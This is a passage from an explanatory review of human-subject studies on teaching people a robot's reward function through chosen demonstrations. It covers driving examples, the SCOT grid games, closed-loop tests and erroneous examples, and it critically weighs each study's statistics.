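- whether the two paths follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of the other car or behind it

The gradual version of the first measure is equivalent to the maximum entropy model.

They recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. In each of six new situations, participants picked the path they thought the car would take from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted for them if they were right and against them if they were wrong.

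The examples that helped people most came from the model with a threshold on physical distance. They led to better scores than the single example chosen for an exact learner (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues made this comparison after seeing which of their five models did best, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The models that measured distance in reward did worst, although the differences between the three measures fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). If this pattern is real, the maximum entropy model may be a poor guide to how people judge a machine's behaviour, even though it is standard for machines that learn from people.

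In a follow-up test, 28 people saw eight randomly chosen situations. They did not do significantly worse than people shown the best model's examples (p = 0.23), and they seemed to do better than people shown the single example.

Huang and colleagues found a likely reason in the participants' mistakes. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it would always merge ahead. They predicted its merging less well than people who had seen no merging. An exact learner would avoid this mistake by inferring the weights from the first merge and using them to work out when the car would merge behind.

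The researchers therefore added examples until the lesson covered all the car's strategies. The best model's expanded lesson led to significantly better scores than random examples, but only barely (p = 0.049) and without a correction for multiple tests. Random examples that covered every strategy did not significantly improve scores (p = 0.159). The researchers also report a marginal overall effect of coverage (p = 0.07), but their reported statistic, F(1,107) = 1.82, corresponds to p = 0.18.

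### When a sufficient set is not enough

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested SCOT's demonstrations on people. They used three grid games, in which an agent delivered a package, chose between two goals, or could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each step. Participants knew which features affected the reward but not their weights. Coloured shapes stood for things like mud, so participants could not guess the weights from everyday knowledge. After watching the demonstrations, participants had to produce the best path in six new grids for each game.

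In the delivery game, the weights were 26 for delivering the package, −3 for entering mud and −1 for each step. Suppose the agent takes ten steps to deliver the package, including a two-step detour around mud. The agent could have quit at the start, so the reward for delivery must be at least as large as the penalty for ten steps. The detour shows that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. Like Cakmak and Lopes, the researchers measured how informative a demonstration was by how far it narrowed the range of possible weights.

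In the first experiment, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per game, either SCOT's set or the same number of less informative ones. The table shows how often they then produced an optimal path.

| Demonstrations | Optimal paths |
|---|---|
| SCOT's set | 61% |
| moderately informative | 65% |
| least informative | 67% |

The differences were not significant (p = 0.30), and with only 18 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, there was no sign of the advantage that SCOT's set would give an IRL learner. Participants also tended to give lower informativeness ratings to demonstrations that scored higher on the mathematical measure of informativeness.

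The same measure did predict which tests people would find difficult. If many different weights lead to the right path, someone with only a rough idea of the reward can still predict that path. In the six-cell grid, a person who believes the weights are (−1, −2) correctly predicts the run from the bottom right but not the one from the top right. Across both of Lee and colleagues' experiments, participants found an optimal path in 89% of the easy tests, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. The most informative runs for an IRL learner are therefore also the hardest for people to predict, which may be why SCOT's set was hard to learn from.

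If so, starting with easier demonstrations should help. In the second experiment, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game, which went from easy to hard, went from hard to easy, or were all hard. Overall scores were almost identical (p = 0.98), and the order of the mixed set made no difference. On the hard tests, people who had seen only hard demonstrations did better than those in the easy-to-hard group, with 46% of paths optimal against 34% (p = 0.05). On the other tests they did slightly worse, though not significantly. People seemed to do best when the tests resembled what they had seen, which would also happen if they copied the demonstrated behaviour without inferring a reward.

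The grids' appearance also affected how well participants did. Half of them saw grids with little clutter, in which each demonstration looked as similar as possible to the previous one. They found the best path in 45% of the hard tests, compared with 31% for those who saw cluttered, dissimilar grids. Appearance had no effect on easier tests. Participants could not replay earlier demonstrations. Some mistook two similar grids for the same one and wondered why the agent had behaved differently.

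### Choosing demonstrations that differ from what people expect

Some of the alternatives SCOT compares with a demonstration make little sense to a person, because they change one action and then return to the robot's own policy. For example, a robot might go around one patch of mud and then drive through another, which no reward function in the delivery game would produce. Lee and colleagues (2022) instead compare the demonstration with the path the person would expect.

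Suppose the robot's weights are again −3 for mud and −1 for a step. It first takes a two-step detour around a patch of mud, so the person learns that mud is bad but not how bad. The robot then demonstrates what it does where avoiding the mud would take four extra steps. Someone who thinks the penalty for mud is very large expects another detour, but the robot drives straight through, because the penalty is only equal to that of three steps. The person can now tell that the penalty for mud is between that of two steps and that of four.

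To find such demonstrations, the algorithm samples reward weights that the person might currently believe. For each sample w and each possible demonstration, it works out the path that the person would expect and derives the constraint

w\*·(μ(demonstration) − μ(expected path)) ≥ 0

where w\* is the robot's true weight vector and μ counts the features along each path. If the two paths are the same, the demonstration adds nothing for someone with that belief. The algorithm picks the demonstration that most reduces the range of weights the person might still believe, then repeats the process with the smaller range. Mirenzi and Admoni later generated comparisons for their simulated teachers in a similar way.

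A second change was to introduce the features in stages. The first demonstrations taught the cost of one feature relative to a step, the next taught the cost of another, and the last combined everything.

Lee and colleagues tested both changes on 216 people and later excluded four as outliers. All four groups saw the same number of demonstrations, and each lesson left an IRL learner with an equally small range of possible weights. This time participants could replay demonstrations before the tests. The table shows the share of optimal paths.

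| Compared with | Features in stages | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-action changes | no | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| one-action changes | yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| what the person expects | no | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| what the person expects | yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Choosing demonstrations against people's expectations lowered the average score on easy tests from 90% to 83% and raised it on hard ones from 37% to 44%. The overall effect was not significant (p = 0.49), and people found these lessons more demanding. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected.

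Introducing features in stages had no significant effect on average either (p = 0.18). But in the table, all of the loss on easy tests came from the group that saw surprising demonstrations without the stages; with the stages, people scored 91%. The complete method also had the highest scores on hard tests and overall, but its lead over the original method was small and not significant.

### Testing people during the lesson

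All of these lessons are fixed in advance, so they cannot adapt when someone misses a point. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests to the lesson, much as BBoxTeacher does for a machine learner. It represents the person's possible beliefs as a set of weight vectors, called particles, each with a probability. After a demonstration, particles that fit its constraints become more likely. The others become less likely the further they are from fitting, but none are ruled out.

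This matters because people do not always learn what a demonstration implies. Suppose someone sees the robot detour around mud but then, in a test, predicts that it will drive through mud to save two steps. The answer suggests they think the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two steps. An exact IRL model would have ruled out that belief after the demonstration, so it could not explain the answer. The particle model can shift probability back to that belief. The program then shows the person the correct path, gives another demonstration of the same point, and tests them again. If they still get it wrong, it keeps testing them and giving feedback until they answer correctly.

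Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of lesson, with 68 people in each group after exclusions. The first was a fixed set of demonstrations, the second added tests with feedback, and the third was the full program. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in all three groups. In later tests on new grids, the average reward lost was 0.42 after the fixed set, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full program. The full program's loss was 43% lower than the fixed set's (p = 0.027). Most of the improvement came from the harder skateboard game, where the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

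Lee and colleagues attribute the result to tailoring the lesson to each person. However, tests and feedback alone produced more than two-thirds of the improvement, and that group's results did not differ significantly from those of either other group. The tests during the lesson also gave people practice at the task they would face at the end, which the group with the fixed set did not get. The experiment therefore does not show how much the tailored demonstrations helped. Participants also could not reliably judge their own progress, since the three groups rated their understanding about equally (p = 0.41).

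### Learning from a wrong path

School teachers sometimes ask students to find and correct the mistake in a worked solution. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this with robot behaviour, using wrong paths based on mistakes that participants in the 2024 study had made. If most wrong answers to a test were the same path, Narayan used that path. Otherwise, Narayan looked for a misconception behind most of them, such as the belief that mud carries a smaller penalty than two steps, and used a common path that reflected it.

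For an IRL learner that already knows the correct path, a wrong one adds almost nothing. Comparing the two gives the constraint

w·(μ(correct path) − μ(wrong path)) > 0

The learner could have derived nearly the same constraint by comparing the correct path with all its alternatives, but the inequality is now strict, because "wrong" means worse than the best path. In the six-cell grid, a learner told that the direct route from the top right is wrong can rule out the weights (−1, −2.539), which make the two routes tie, and the reward that is zero everywhere, whereas an optimal demonstration rules out neither. For a person, though, the main benefit would be that it draws attention to an alternative they might not have considered or might have thought was right.

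Narayan divided 39 people into three groups. All saw the same demonstrations of a delivery task and a skateboard task and faced the same test grids during the lesson. One group predicted the robot's path, the second also explained its predictions, and the third saw a wrong path, explained the mistake, then gave a correct path and explained it. Anyone who answered incorrectly then saw the correct path. Everyone took a test right after the lesson, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second test.

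The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of correct paths or in lost reward on either test. They also gave similar ratings of how much they had learned and how taxing it was. From the first test to the second, the average number of correct answers fell in the group that only made predictions and rose in the other two. Narayan takes this as a sign that explanations and erroneous examples help people remember a policy, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59). Lost reward fell most in the group that explained its predictions without seeing any wrong paths, so even the trend gives no particular support to erroneous examples. Each group started with only 12 to 14 people, and Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 per group, and perhaps 40.

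### How closely people resemble an IRL learner

People's explanations suggest that many of them think about rewards. In the 2021 study, two coders independently classified 47 optional comments about how participants had learned. They judged 25 and 27 of the comments, respectively, to describe reasoning about rewards, and seven and nine to describe copying. In Narayan's study, where explanations were part of the task, 15 of the 25 people who gave them wrote mostly about costs and trade-offs. One described "testing my theory of green's value". The 15 generally made better predictions than the others, although Narayan notes that people who naturally reason this way may simply be better at the task.

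People may reason about rewards less naturally than the 2021 comments suggest, because the instructions told participants that a path's score depended on a weighted combination of features. How people learn may also depend on how many demonstrations they have seen. Comments about rewards made up 32% of the total when people saw two or three demonstrations per game, and 68% when they saw five. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on copying when a task is unfamiliar.

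Even people who reason about rewards do so less precisely than the algorithms assume. An IRL learner given any of the 2022 study's lessons would have predicted every path correctly, apart from ties, but people averaged 40% on the hard tests. The driving study suggests that people also benefit from demonstrations that SCOT would leave out as redundant, since participants needed to see the car merge both ahead and behind even when one example was mathematically enough.

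The low scores could also come from poor planning. To predict a path, a person has to infer the weights and then plan with them, and on the hard tests the best path may be only a step or two better than the next best. Someone could have learned the weights correctly and still chosen the wrong path. None of these studies included a group that already knew the true weights, so their results cannot separate failures to infer the reward from failures to plan with it.
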